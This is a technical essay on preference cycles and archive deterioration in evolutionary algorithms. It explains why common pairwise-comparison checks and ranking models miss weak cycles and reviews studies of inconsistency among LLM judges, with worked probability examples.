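Researchers have known about this problem since at least 1999, when Hanne's *On the convergence of multiobjective evolutionary algorithms* examined the possibility of temporary deterioration. *On Sequential Online Archiving of Objective Vectors* (López-Ibáñez, Knowles and Laumanns, 2011) says that an archive deteriorates if it ever contains a solution dominated by one it contained earlier. Five of the nine archiving methods compared in the paper can do this. With three of the five, including those from the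 algorithms NSGA-II and SPEA2, the archive as a whole can become worse than an earlier version of itself, as in the example with *b* and *e*.

Li and Yao (2019), in *An empirical investigation of the optimality and monotonicity properties of multiobjective archiving*, measured how often algorithms accept a solution that is dominated by one they had discarded. They ran eight algorithms 30 times each on 37 test problems with two to five objectives. Each run evaluated 30,000 solutions, with an archive of about 100. All eight algorithms sometimes accepted such solutions. MOEA/D was the worst affected, accepting them in nearly 10% of the cases it considered.

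Li and Yao also checked the undominated solutions in each final archive against every solution the same run had produced. With NSGA-II, an average of only 74% were still undominated. The best algorithm, SMS-EMOA, averaged 99.9%, probably because it scores the whole archive with a single number that almost never falls. The results varied widely between problems, and NSGA-II's figure was 34% on one problem and 100% on the easiest. These percentages don't show how much worse the dominated solutions were.

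Once its archive is full, a program can avoid deterioration by admitting a new option only if it dominates one already there. López-Ibáñez and colleagues warn that such an archive tends to narrow to a small region of the possible trade-offs, so the user may see many similar designs and miss quite different ones. The rule favors options that arrive early, which is also why a cautious panel turns down (1000, 9).

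The harm also depends on what the program uses the archive for. Li and colleagues distinguish between storing the best solutions for the user and supplying starting points for new ones, and note that properties desirable for storage may not be desirable for search. A program can therefore let its working set drift and keep good solutions in a separate archive. *When to Truncate the Archive?* (2025) reports growing interest in using large or even unlimited archives to store them.

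## Why pairwise comparisons can miss the cycle

A panel can guard against a weak cycle only if it knows that its verdicts contain one, and the usual ways of collecting and checking pairwise verdicts often miss it, even on the small panel that judged the long and short answers. Evaluator 1 ranks the answers C, A, B, and evaluator 2 ranks them A, B, C. Under the any-evaluator rule, A beats B, B ties with C, and C ties with A.

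No single pair looks wrong, because a win and a tie are both ordinary verdicts. Any two of the three verdicts also fit a consistent ranking. The contradiction appears only when all three are considered together, and even then many consistency checks fail to detect it.

### Counting only outright wins

The classic check, by the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, counts circular triads, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The score is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible for n options, which is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. It is 1 for perfectly consistent verdicts and 0 for the most circular ones. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) apply this check to language models that decide which patients or homeless households should come first. *Diagnosing LLM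 Judge Reliability* (2026) also counts only loops of three outright preferences, as a share of all possible triples.

A check of this kind always finds no strict cycles on the two-evaluator panel, however many weak cycles there are. This is because consistent evaluators who rank every pair cannot produce a strict cycle under the any-evaluator rule.

The classic score isn't defined when there are ties. The standard shortcut for T starts from the number of triples and subtracts s(s − 1)/2 for each option, where s is the number of options it beats. In a three-way tie, no option beats another, so every s is 0 and the shortcut gives one circular triad even though the ranking is transitive.

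With ties allowed, the three pairwise verdicts on a triple can form 27 patterns, of which 13 are transitive. The other 14 are 2 strict cycles, 6 patterns with two wins and a tie, and 6 with one win and two ties. Of these 14, consistent evaluators using the any-evaluator rule can produce only the 6 with one win and two ties. Kułakowski's *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the classic inconsistency score to count all 14. Without ties, at most two of the four triples among four options can be inconsistent, but with ties all four can be. In Kułakowski's example, A beats B, C beats D, and every other pair ties. Two evaluators who rank the options A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B produce this pattern under the any-evaluator rule, so consistent evaluators can produce the maximum number of inconsistent triples without any strict cycles.

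Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six fairly small language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. They asked about each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. For every model and both collections, strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples, while one win and two ties made up 3.6% to 29.3%. The zeros are not very surprising, since a strict cycle here would need the same loop in both orders. Up to 4.9% of triples had two wins and a tie, which two consistent evaluators could not produce, so the verdicts from one order alone must have formed a strict cycle in those triples.

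In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) count both circular chains and contradictions that involve ties, and find that ties cause most of the inconsistency. They propose breaking the ties, for example by using the probabilities that a judge assigns to a win, a tie and a loss. This makes sense for a single judge whose tie may hide a slight preference. On the two-evaluator panel, however, the ties come from opposed preferences, so the panel has no slight preference to recover. Tossing a coin for each tie would produce a transitive ranking three times out of four and a strict cycle the rest of the time, and neither result would show that the evaluators had disagreed.

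The range of probabilities counted as a tie also affects how often verdicts are non-transitive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counts a judge's preference as a tie if its probability lies between 0.475 and 0.525. With GPT-4-Turbo judging three models of similar quality, 8.45% of instructions gave non-transitive verdicts, compared with 2.86% without the tie band. With GPT-3.5-Turbo judging another set of three models, removing the band lowered the figure from 22.48% to 0.25%. The judges' probabilities were the same with and without the band, so the whole difference came from the definition of a tie.

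### Comparing everything with one baseline

Options can be ranked with fewer comparisons by comparing each one with a single baseline and counting how often it wins. The benchmark AlpacaEval ranks language models this way, with GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline. Ranking 20 models takes 19 comparisons per instruction, whereas comparing every pair would take 190. But two options are never compared unless one of them is the baseline, so no three options are all compared with one another.

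The table shows the ranking that the two-evaluator panel would reach with each baseline. An option counts as winning half the time against itself.

| Baseline | A wins | B wins | C wins | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | A and C level, B last |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% | A first, B and C level |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | all level |

With C as the baseline, A and B look equally good even though both evaluators put A above B. Each row is a transitive ranking, so someone who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a cycle. Comparing the rows would reveal a problem, and Xu and colleagues found that rankings of language models changed with the baseline.

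Comparing options against a shared baseline, C, can hide a unanimous preference but can't reverse it. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who ranks B above C also ranks A above C, so A beats C at least as often as B does. If no evaluator ranks any options as tied, the two win rates are equal only when nobody ranks C between A and B. On a large panel, somebody usually ranks C between them, which gives A the higher win rate. The method still wouldn't show the ties that complete the cycle, because it uses the results against C to place A and B on a single scale.

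Adding a second baseline doesn't help much. With C and D as baselines, the panel could complete triangles that contain both, but it would still never compare A with B.

### Fitting one score to each option

A panel that does compare every pair often summarises the results with a Bradley–Terry model. Like a single reward model, this always gives a transitive ranking. On the two-evaluator panel, A has three wins, C has two and B has one. The best-fitting strengths are about 4.54 for A, 2.13 for C and 1 for B, which gives the ranking A, C, B, a ranking neither evaluator holds.

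| Contest | Share of votes | Model's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 82% | 18 points |
| B over C | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| C over A | 50% | 32% | 18 points |

The cycle now appears in the differences between the votes and the predictions. The best fit has to reproduce each option's total number of wins, so if it predicts too few wins for A against B, it must predict too many for A against C, and so on around the loop. If each pair has the same number of votes, all three differences must be equal.

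The differences between the votes and the model's predictions are a poor guide to weak cycles. On Condorcet's panel, the votes differ from the predictions by 17 points, almost as much as in the table, yet the any-evaluator rule gives no cycle.

A real weak cycle can also be almost undetectable in pairwise comparisons. In a panel of ten evaluators, eight might rank the options A, C, B, while one ranks them C, A, B and one ranks them A, B, C. The any-evaluator rule produces the same weak cycle as before, because everyone prefers A to B and each of the other pairs has one dissenter. The model predicts that A beats B 99% of the time and that A beats C and C beats B 91% of the time. The actual shares are 100%, 90% and 90%. With ten votes per pair, a one-point discrepancy is too small to notice. The fitted ranking A, C, B also seems a fair summary of the panel's views, so missing the cycle matters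 only if the panel goes on to act on single votes.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) gives a more general way to separate scores from cycles. It treats each verdict as a flow between two options, with the margin of victory as the size of the flow. The curl of a triangle is the sum of the margins around it. If each margin is the difference between two options' scores, the curl is zero, because (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0 for any scores a, b and c. A nonzero curl therefore measures inconsistency that no set of scores could produce.

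This works well if the margins have meaningful sizes but badly if they record only wins, ties and losses as 1, 0 and −1. The panel's weak cycle then has a curl of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, the same as an ordinary ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C (1 + 1 − 1 = 1). Curl can therefore identify a strict cycle, which has a curl of 3, but can't distinguish a weak cycle from a transitive ranking.

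A model that gives each option two numbers, x and y, can represent the cycle. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) sets the log-odds that option *i* beats option *j* to *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. If every y is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the preferences can form a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, the log-odds are 15 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 25 for C over A. In a Bradley–Terry model, these three values would have to add up to zero.

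However, Liu and colleagues use the model to find the single list that best fits the comparisons, and a list cannot contain a cycle. On the two-evaluator panel, the two even splits have log-odds of zero. The unanimous vote would have infinite log-odds, which the model doesn't allow, so an analyst would have to replace it with a large number. The lists ABC, ACB and CAB then fit equally well, since only the order of A and B affects the fit. The model still includes all three verdicts, but the list alone shows C in an arbitrary position.

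### Leaving some pairs untested

Comparing every pair takes more work as the number of options grows, so researchers often test a random sample. If they test each pair with probability *q*, independently of the others, they test all three pairs in a given triangle with probability *q*³. This is 2.7% at *q* = 0.3 and 12.5% at *q* = 0.5. For a 95% chance of testing all three, they would need to test about 98% of pairs.

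A sample is much better for estimating how common cycles are than for finding a particular one. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the rate of circular triads among the fully tested triples is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, because the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the results. The same reasoning applies to weak cycles. Fifty options form 19,600 triples, and at *q* = 0.3 a researcher can expect to test all three pairs in about 529 of them.

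But many weak cycles may depend on the same pair. If A over B is the only unanimous verdict among fifty options, each of the other 48 ties with both and forms a weak cycle with them. A researcher who doesn't test A against B will miss all 48 cycles, so at *q* = 0.3 the chance of finding even one is slightly below 30%.

The problem is worse if the sample also leaves out evaluators. On the two-evaluator panel, finding the cycle requires four verdicts: both evaluators' on A and B, evaluator 2's on B and C, and evaluator 1's on C and A. If each evaluator judges each pair with probability 0.3, the chance of collecting all four is 0.8%. With a panel of ten and only one dissenter on each contested pair, finding the cycle takes twelve verdicts, and the chance is about one in two million.

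Many studies save money by sending each pair to a single evaluator, so disagreements between evaluators are never recorded as ties. If a coin toss decides who judges each pair in the example, the result is a transitive ranking three times out of four and a strict cycle otherwise, the same as when the panel breaks its ties at random.

Checking only triangles is enough to detect cycles when the panel has compared every pair. According to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, this no longer holds when some comparisons are missing, because a longer loop may contain no triangle whose three pairs were all compared. The evaluators in the earlier example rank four options A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B. If they compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, then A beats B, B ties with C, C beats D, and D ties with A. Each of the four possible triangles is missing a comparison,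 so checking triangles would miss this loop.

Matching models of similar strength may make a cycle even easier to miss. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament in which each new model faces one random opponent and then the models with the closest estimated strengths. Adding a model to a list of 20 this way takes five comparisons instead of 20. This is an efficient way to estimate scores, but a weak cycle requires one pair on which all the evaluators agree, and they are probably less likely to all agree on close opponents than on distant ones.

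### What pairs cannot show about larger menus

Complete pairwise votes always determine whether the any-evaluator rule has a cycle. They still leave out information that matters when a panel chooses from three or more options at once. Take three options with these scores:

| Option | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| M | 4 | 4 |

The rule accepts M in both of its pairwise comparisons, since evaluator 2 prefers it to X and evaluator 1 prefers it to Y. But when both evaluators choose from all three options, evaluator 1 picks X and evaluator 2 picks Y, so nobody picks M. All three pairwise comparisons are ties, as they are on Condorcet's panel, where every option is somebody's first choice. The pairwise results alone therefore aren't enough to tell the two panels apart.

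Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, study this gap for one person who has a set of probabilities in mind. The set is convex, which means that it includes every weighted average of its members. They compare two standards for an acceptable option:

- Maximality: for each rival, there is some probability in the set under which the option does at least as well as that rival.
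- E-admissibility: there is one probability in the set under which the option does at least as well as every rival.

Maximality allows a different probability for each rival, so pairwise comparisons are enough to test for it. The maximal options are those that are unbeaten under the any-evaluator rule. Every E-admissible option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be E-admissible.

In their example, option f gives 1 unit of utility in the first of two states and nothing in the second, g does the reverse, and h gives 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Option h beats f when this probability is below 0.4 and beats g when it is above 0.6, so h is maximal. But at any probability, f or g has an expected utility of at least 0.5, compared with 0.4 for h, so h is never the best of the three and is not E-admissible. The scores of X, Y and M are the utilities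 of f, g and h multiplied by ten, with evaluators in place of states.

It's not obvious that the panel should reject M. A cautious chooser who ranks options by their lowest expected utility would pick h alone, because it guarantees 0.4 while f and g might be worth only 0.25. M could likewise appeal to a panel that wants to spare everyone a very bad result.

The case against M is stronger if the panel can toss a coin. An even chance of X or Y is worth 5 points on average to each evaluator, while M is worth only 4. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of probabilities is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, then for any option that isn't E-admissible, some mixture of E-admissible options has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. The two standards therefore coincide when the person can choose any mixture, as Peter Walley had already shown.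 They also coincide if the set is open and the options are all the mixtures of a finite list.

The equivalence fails for some sets that are neither open nor closed. In a second example, with three states, one option always pays 0.2, another pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, and g pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. At every probability in the set, one of the first two options beats g, but no single mixture of them beats g across the whole set. The sure 0.2 merely ties with g on a part of the boundary that belongs to the set. Mixing in any amount of the second option makes the mixture better than g there, but worse than g near another part of the boundary, which the set excludes. Pairwise comparisons therefore never eliminate g, even when every mixture is available. Schervish and colleagues conclude that E-admissibility does not in general reduce to pairwise comparisons.

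This exception doesn't arise when a panel has finitely many evaluators, because the possible weightings of their scores form a closed set. A mixture can then always expose an option like M, provided that the evaluators value a coin toss between two options at the average of the two scores and the panel is willing to use one.

However, an option can be worth keeping even if no evaluator ranks it first. If M scored 6 with both evaluators, neither would pick it from the three. But it would have the highest total, and no mixture of X and Y would be better for both. E-admissibility would accept M because the convex set also includes compromises between the evaluators.

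Pairwise vote shares can also fail to distinguish populations with different rankings. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations that rank options a, b and c. In the first, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank them a, b, c, and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pairwise vote is an even split in both populations. However, a third of the first population would choose b as their favourite of the three, while nobody in the second would. The position of b also varies as much as that of a or c in the first population, whereas everyone in the second ranks it in the middle.

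Ouaguenouni and colleagues therefore propose recording the share of people who would choose each option from every possible menu. They prove that no fixed menu size is always enough, because for any size *k*, two populations can give identical results on all menus of up to *k* options but differ on a menu of *k* + 1. Pairs are enough if preferences are single-peaked or follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings. A panel that can't rely on either assumption could ask each evaluator for a favourite from the full menu.

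### A test that finds the cycle

To find a weak cycle, a panel needs to keep the information that the common methods discard, including who gave each verdict. It could use this procedure:

1. Ask every evaluator about all three sides of each triangle, and record the answers separately, including ties.
2. Find the pairs on which every evaluator strictly prefers the same option.
3. For each such pair, with A above B, look for a chain of weak preferences that leads from B back to A. If every evaluator has ranked every pair consistently, it is enough to find one option C that somebody ranks at least as high as A and somebody else ranks no higher than B.

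In the original example, the test starts from the evaluators' unanimous ranking of A and B and shows that C completes the cycle. The record also shows whose preference produced each step on which the evaluators disagree.

Judging every pair of fifty options would take each evaluator 1,225 comparisons. If the evaluators are consistent, a standard sorting method can find each one's full ranking with at most 237 comparisons, and the remaining verdicts can be inferred from that ranking. But sorting assumes that each evaluator's own preferences contain no loops, so it cannot detect any.

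Mistakes can make the test miss real cycles and report false ones. Suppose ten evaluators all really rank three options A, C, B, but each gets any given pair wrong 5% of the time, independently. About 10% of the time, the verdict on A and B will be unanimous while at least one mistake turns each of the other two verdicts into a tie, and the test will report a cycle even though the evaluators actually agree. If there is a real cycle, the test will miss it whenever a mistake breaks the unanimity, which happens about 40% of the time.

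Asking each question three times, as *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* does, and taking each evaluator's majority answer would cut false alarms to about 0.5% and missed cycles to about 7%, assuming mistakes are independent. Repetition wouldn't correct a judge that always prefers longer answers.

The panel should also check what kind of ties it has found. Brocai and Becker argue that one win and two ties can be a reasonable result when C lies between A and B in quality and is too close to both for the judge to tell it apart from them. In their data, the rate of non-transitive triples had a correlation of 0.928 with the rate at which judges changed their verdicts when the options were presented in a different order. Most of those cycles therefore seem to resemble the coffee drinker's, with ties that come from indecision. If each evaluator gives the same answer in both orders but the evaluators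 contradict one another, the ties come from disagreement, and a more sensitive judge would not remove them.

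## Evidence from panels of judges

How often the any-evaluator rule produces a weak cycle depends on how similar the evaluators are. Most published studies count either strict cycles in one judge's verdicts or cycles in a majority vote, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to this rule.

### What chance predicts

Suppose *n* evaluators each rank three options at random, independently and without ties. A pair is unanimous if every evaluator ranks it in the same order. A weak cycle occurs when exactly one pair is unanimous, and we can find its probability in four steps.

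1. All *n* evaluators rank A above B with probability 2^(−n). There are six such possibilities, two for each pair, so the expected number of unanimous pairs is 6·2^(−n), or 3·2^(1−n).
2. All three pairs are unanimous only if everyone gives the same ranking. There are six rankings, so the probability is 6·6^(−n), or 6^(1−n).
3. Two pairs are unanimous if everyone puts the same option first, or everyone puts the same option last. Each of these six events has probability 3^(−n), which gives a total of 2·3^(1−n). That total counts panels with identical rankings twice, once for the top option and once for the bottom one. The probability of exactly two unanimous pairs is therefore 2·3^(1−n) − 2·6^(1−n).
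4. The expected number in step 1 equals the probability of exactly one unanimous pair, plus twice the probability of two, plus three times the probability of three. Subtracting the last two terms leaves the probability of a weak cycle:

3·2^(1−n) − 4·3^(1−n) + 6^(1−n)

| Evaluators | Weak cycle | Three-way tie | Transitive, with a strict preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 19% |
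| 4 | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| 5 | 14% | 84% | 2% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 98.9% | 0.03% |

The figures in the second column fall only because unanimity disappears as panels grow, and the rule then ties everything. Nine random evaluators rarely agree on any strict preference. Among random panels that reach at least one, the share with a weak cycle rises from 40% for two evaluators to 63% for three, 85% for five and 97% for nine.

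A long list of options also gives a rare cycle many chances to occur. With fifty options, nine random evaluators would produce about 218 weak cycles on average.

Under majority voting, by contrast, three random evaluators produce Condorcet's cycle in only 1 of 18 cases, or 5.6%, and the share rises to about 9% as the panel grows.

### Judges who mostly agree

Real judges do not rank at random. Suppose each judge independently gives the same shared ranking of the three options 80% of the time and a random ranking otherwise. The probability of a weak cycle is then 12% for two judges, 16% for three, 22% for five and 25% for nine, and it starts to fall only beyond nine judges. Two such judges usually give identical rankings, so adding more mainly introduces disagreement at first, and the loss of unanimity matters only later.

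For a panel of nine, the figure goes from about 1% to 25% depending on how similar the judges are assumed to be. If the judges were identical, it would be zero.

There is some evidence on how similar LLM judges are, although it concerns labels and not rankings. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers a task in which they had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority label from 100 human annotators. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated, and converted the average correlation φ into an effective number of independent votes:

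effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With *k* = 9 judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. Two further datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a task of choosing the better of two answers gave 2.0. The first five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes, so the last four added very little.

The formula's figure of two judges may not apply to weak cycles, because the formula describes how much reliability a panel gains by averaging, whereas the any-evaluator rule depends on unanimity. Kohli's counts of unanimous judgments are more relevant, although applying them to cycles is an inference because Kohli did not collect rankings. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items. With the same average error rate of about 32%, nine independent judges would all be right on only about 29 items, and three would all be right on about 308. All nine judges were wrong on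 51 items, compared with about 34 expected from three independent judges and 106 from two. By this measure, the nine judges behaved like a panel of roughly three.

Adding an exact copy of an evaluator never changes the any-evaluator rule's result, so a panel made of copies of two judges gives the same result as those two judges alone. Judges who are merely correlated can still disagree, so each extra judge is another chance for an unusual verdict to remove a strict preference.

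The figures for small random panels are probably a better guide to nine LLM judges than the 1.1% in the table. In the example with a shared ranking, nine judges have a weak cycle about as often as four random judges. But correlation can also reduce cycles by making the judges agree on everything, and we cannot tell from Kohli's data which effect is larger for rankings.

### Strict cycles within one judge

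*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* examined four LLM judges separately, so each cycle it found lies within one judge's preferences. It used 30 articles from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and eight summaries of each article. The judges compared every pair of summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They had to name a winner each time, which rules out ties and therefore weak cycles.

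On average, strict cycles made up 0.8% to 4.1% of an article's triples, depending on the judge and the criterion, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle. This gap arises partly because each article has many triples, though the study presents the low average as hiding widespread inconsistency. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so one cycle in an article is a rate of only 1.8%. If cycles occurred independently in 0.8% of triples, about 36% of articles would have at least one. Llama 3.1 70B had that average on coherence, and 33% of articles had at least one cycle in its judgments.

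Mistral Small's cycles on coherence were concentrated in a few articles. On average, 4.1% of triples were cyclic. If the cycles had been spread evenly, about 90% of articles would have had one, but only 50% did. In the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples (30%) were cyclic, more than the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

Cycles were also more common on some criteria than on others. With Llama 3.1 70B, 33% of articles had a cycle on coherence and 67% had one on fluency. The study's explanation is that nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judges had little to distinguish them by.

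Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, reported an apparently much higher rate of cycles. Llama 3 70B wrote ten answers to each problem in HumanEval (programming) and MATH (competition mathematics), and GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4o's verdicts contained a cycle for 64% of the programming problems and 38% of the mathematics problems.

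These cycles again come from one judge. The figures again count problems with at least one cycle, which means little without knowing how many options each problem had. Here each problem had ten answers, which form 120 triples. If cycles were spread evenly, 64% of problems would contain one even if less than 1% of triples were cyclic. GPT-4o may therefore have been no less consistent than the judges of the summaries.

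### Pooling can remove a judge's cycles

Xu and colleagues studied two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the AlpacaEval instructions. Each verdict was the average of several answers from the same judge, with the two responses shown in both orders. The non-transitivity they found on individual instructions therefore occurs among a single judge's verdicts, though averaging over the two orders is already a small amount of pooling.

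The test used four sets of three language models, with different gaps in quality. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were clearly separated and on 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the figure stayed between 21% and 23% for all four sets. These counts include patterns with ties, and the definition of a tie accounts for much of them, as the effect of the tie band showed.

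The order in which the responses are presented explains much of the remaining non-transitivity. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the responses swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdicts much less often, but some were non-transitive even on instructions where none of the three changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo may apply different criteria to different pairs when the responses are similar in quality.

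Changing the prompt gave mixed results. A checklist slightly reduced non-transitive verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step made its verdicts less sensitive to order but more often non-transitive. Allowing it to declare ties made both problems worse.

Xu and colleagues then averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions to get a single win rate for each pair of language models. The twenty models form 1,140 triples, and none contained a strict cycle. Only a few cycles appeared when the researchers assigned the order at random and asked only once. Pooling removed cycles here because inconsistent preferences on an occasional instruction had little effect on an average over hundreds.

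If the any-evaluator rule were applied to the same data, with each instruction counted as an evaluator, one unusual instruction would be enough to block a strict preference. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a weak model probably wins a few of them even against a strong one, so almost every pair would tie.

The choice of baseline affected the rankings even without strict cycles. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 lists. On average, two lists placed 61% of the models in the same position. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, each won half of their direct contests, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. They tie when either is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline. These three win rates contain no strict cycle, so a ranking that changes with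 the baseline is not by itself evidence of one.

### One judge as several hidden rankings

A single judge may resemble a panel. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, proposed that one model's inconsistent answers come from a mixture of consistent rankings. On this view, the model answers each question as if it had first drawn one of several rankings at random. Its overall win rates combine those rankings and can therefore form a cycle, as majority preferences can in Condorcet's paradox.

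The test covered seven openly available models and four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks had factual answers: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The others asked which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The car question came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings of the question, several times each.

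If a model chose from a single ranking with random errors, and it picked A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it would pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues found that all seven models violated this condition on all four tasks by more than sampling error could explain, even with the order and wording held fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

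Violating the condition does not always produce a cycle. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time violates it, but its majority choices are still transitive. The test therefore shows that a single ranking with simple random errors describes the choices poorly, but it does not measure how common cycles are.

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own weight and rate of random answers. They summarised the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight. On the Moral Machine task, this number was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.85 for Qwen 3.6 35B, 3.86 for gpt-oss-20b and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was 2.57 for crowdsourced human answers to the same kind of dilemma.

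The mixture often predicted new answers better than a single Bradley–Terry model did, but there are reasons for caution. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about what happens inside them. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so estimates near five are less reliable. The explanation also seems incomplete. The earlier test had found violations in all 28 combinations of model and task, but the fitted number of rankings was 1.00 in eight of them, so hidden rankings cannot explain the violations in those eight.

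If the explanation is right for some models, a single judge can cause the same problem as a panel under the any-evaluator rule. A developer might ask the same judge several times and accept a new answer if it wins at least once. That applies the any-evaluator rule to whichever hidden rankings the judge draws. If two of those rankings agree only that A beats B, the procedure can move from A to C and then to B. Chawla and colleagues did not test such a procedure.

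### Merging the verdicts of several judges

Hu and colleagues came closest to using the any-evaluator rule on a panel of separate LLM judges. Their method first merges the judges' verdicts by the union rule that Endriss and Grandi describe, so at that stage the arrows in the merged graph are the any-evaluator rule's weak preferences, apart from ties in individual judges' verdicts.

The method then adds up the strength of each arrow across the judges and removes weak arrows until no loops are left. Two judges who disagree about a pair produce a loop of two opposite arrows, so this step breaks these two-arrow loops as well as longer ones. The final ranking is therefore closer to a weighted majority than to the any-evaluator rule.

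In one experiment, three small judges chose among ten answers from a larger model on five benchmarks. When Hu and colleagues removed the cycles, the average score of the chosen answers rose from 54.9 to 56.1. They take such improvements as a sign that most of the cycles they observed were noise. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong and a disagreement usually means that a judge has made a mistake. It is much less plausible when two judges disagree about how long an answer should be. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of weak cycles, because the same step removes the ties.

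In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, the published version of this work, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) again evaluate the method by how well it ranks models, selects answers and chooses training data. These results show whether the final rankings are useful, but not how often the union of the judges' arrows contained a weak cycle that random error could not explain.

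### Accuracy, speed and length as evaluators

An evaluator can also be a metric. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated the metrics of a benchmark as voters and the language models as candidates. They used HELM MMLU, which tests 23 models on 57 subjects and records how accurate they are, how long they take and how much text they produce. On the subject of formal logic, the three metrics rank three of the models as follows, with the best first:

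- Accuracy: GPT-4 (0.65), Qwen1.5 (0.49), GPT-3.5 (0.40)
- Time: Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds), GPT-3.5 (0.41), GPT-4 (0.49)
- Length of output: GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes), GPT-4 (1.17), Qwen1.5 (2.00)

These rankings match those on Condorcet's panel. Majority voting gives the strict cycle GPT-4 ≻ Qwen1.5 ≻ GPT-3.5 ≻ GPT-4. Each metric is consistent on its own, so the cycle comes entirely from pooling them. Gordienko and colleagues searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

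The any-evaluator rule ties all three models here, as it does for any three options in a majority cycle when no evaluator has ties. A majority cycle therefore rules out a weak cycle of the any-evaluator rule on the same three options. Suppose one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The last two majorities share at least one member, who ranks the options B, C, A and so prefers B to A. The panel therefore isn't unanimous that A beats B, and the same argument applies to the other two pairs. Without a unanimous pair, the rule produces no strict preference, which a weak cycle requires.

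Removing any one of the three metrics brings the weak cycle back:

| Metrics on the panel | What they agree on | Any-evaluator rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and time | Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5 | weak cycle, with GPT-4 tied with both |
| Accuracy and length | GPT-4 above Qwen1.5 | weak cycle, with GPT-3.5 tied with both |
| Time and length | GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 | weak cycle, with Qwen1.5 tied with both |
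| All three | nothing | three-way tie |

The first row describes a mistake a real user could make. Someone using Qwen1.5 who cares about accuracy and speed might switch to GPT-4 because it is more accurate, then to GPT-3.5 because it is faster than GPT-4. They would end up with a model that is both less accurate and slower than Qwen1.5.

The same thing happens with any three evaluators who produce a majority cycle. Their rankings must be A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and any two of these agree on exactly one pair. So in each of the 51 subjects, the any-evaluator rule would produce a weak cycle on a panel of two metrics, except possibly where the majority cycle depended on breaking ties between equal scores.

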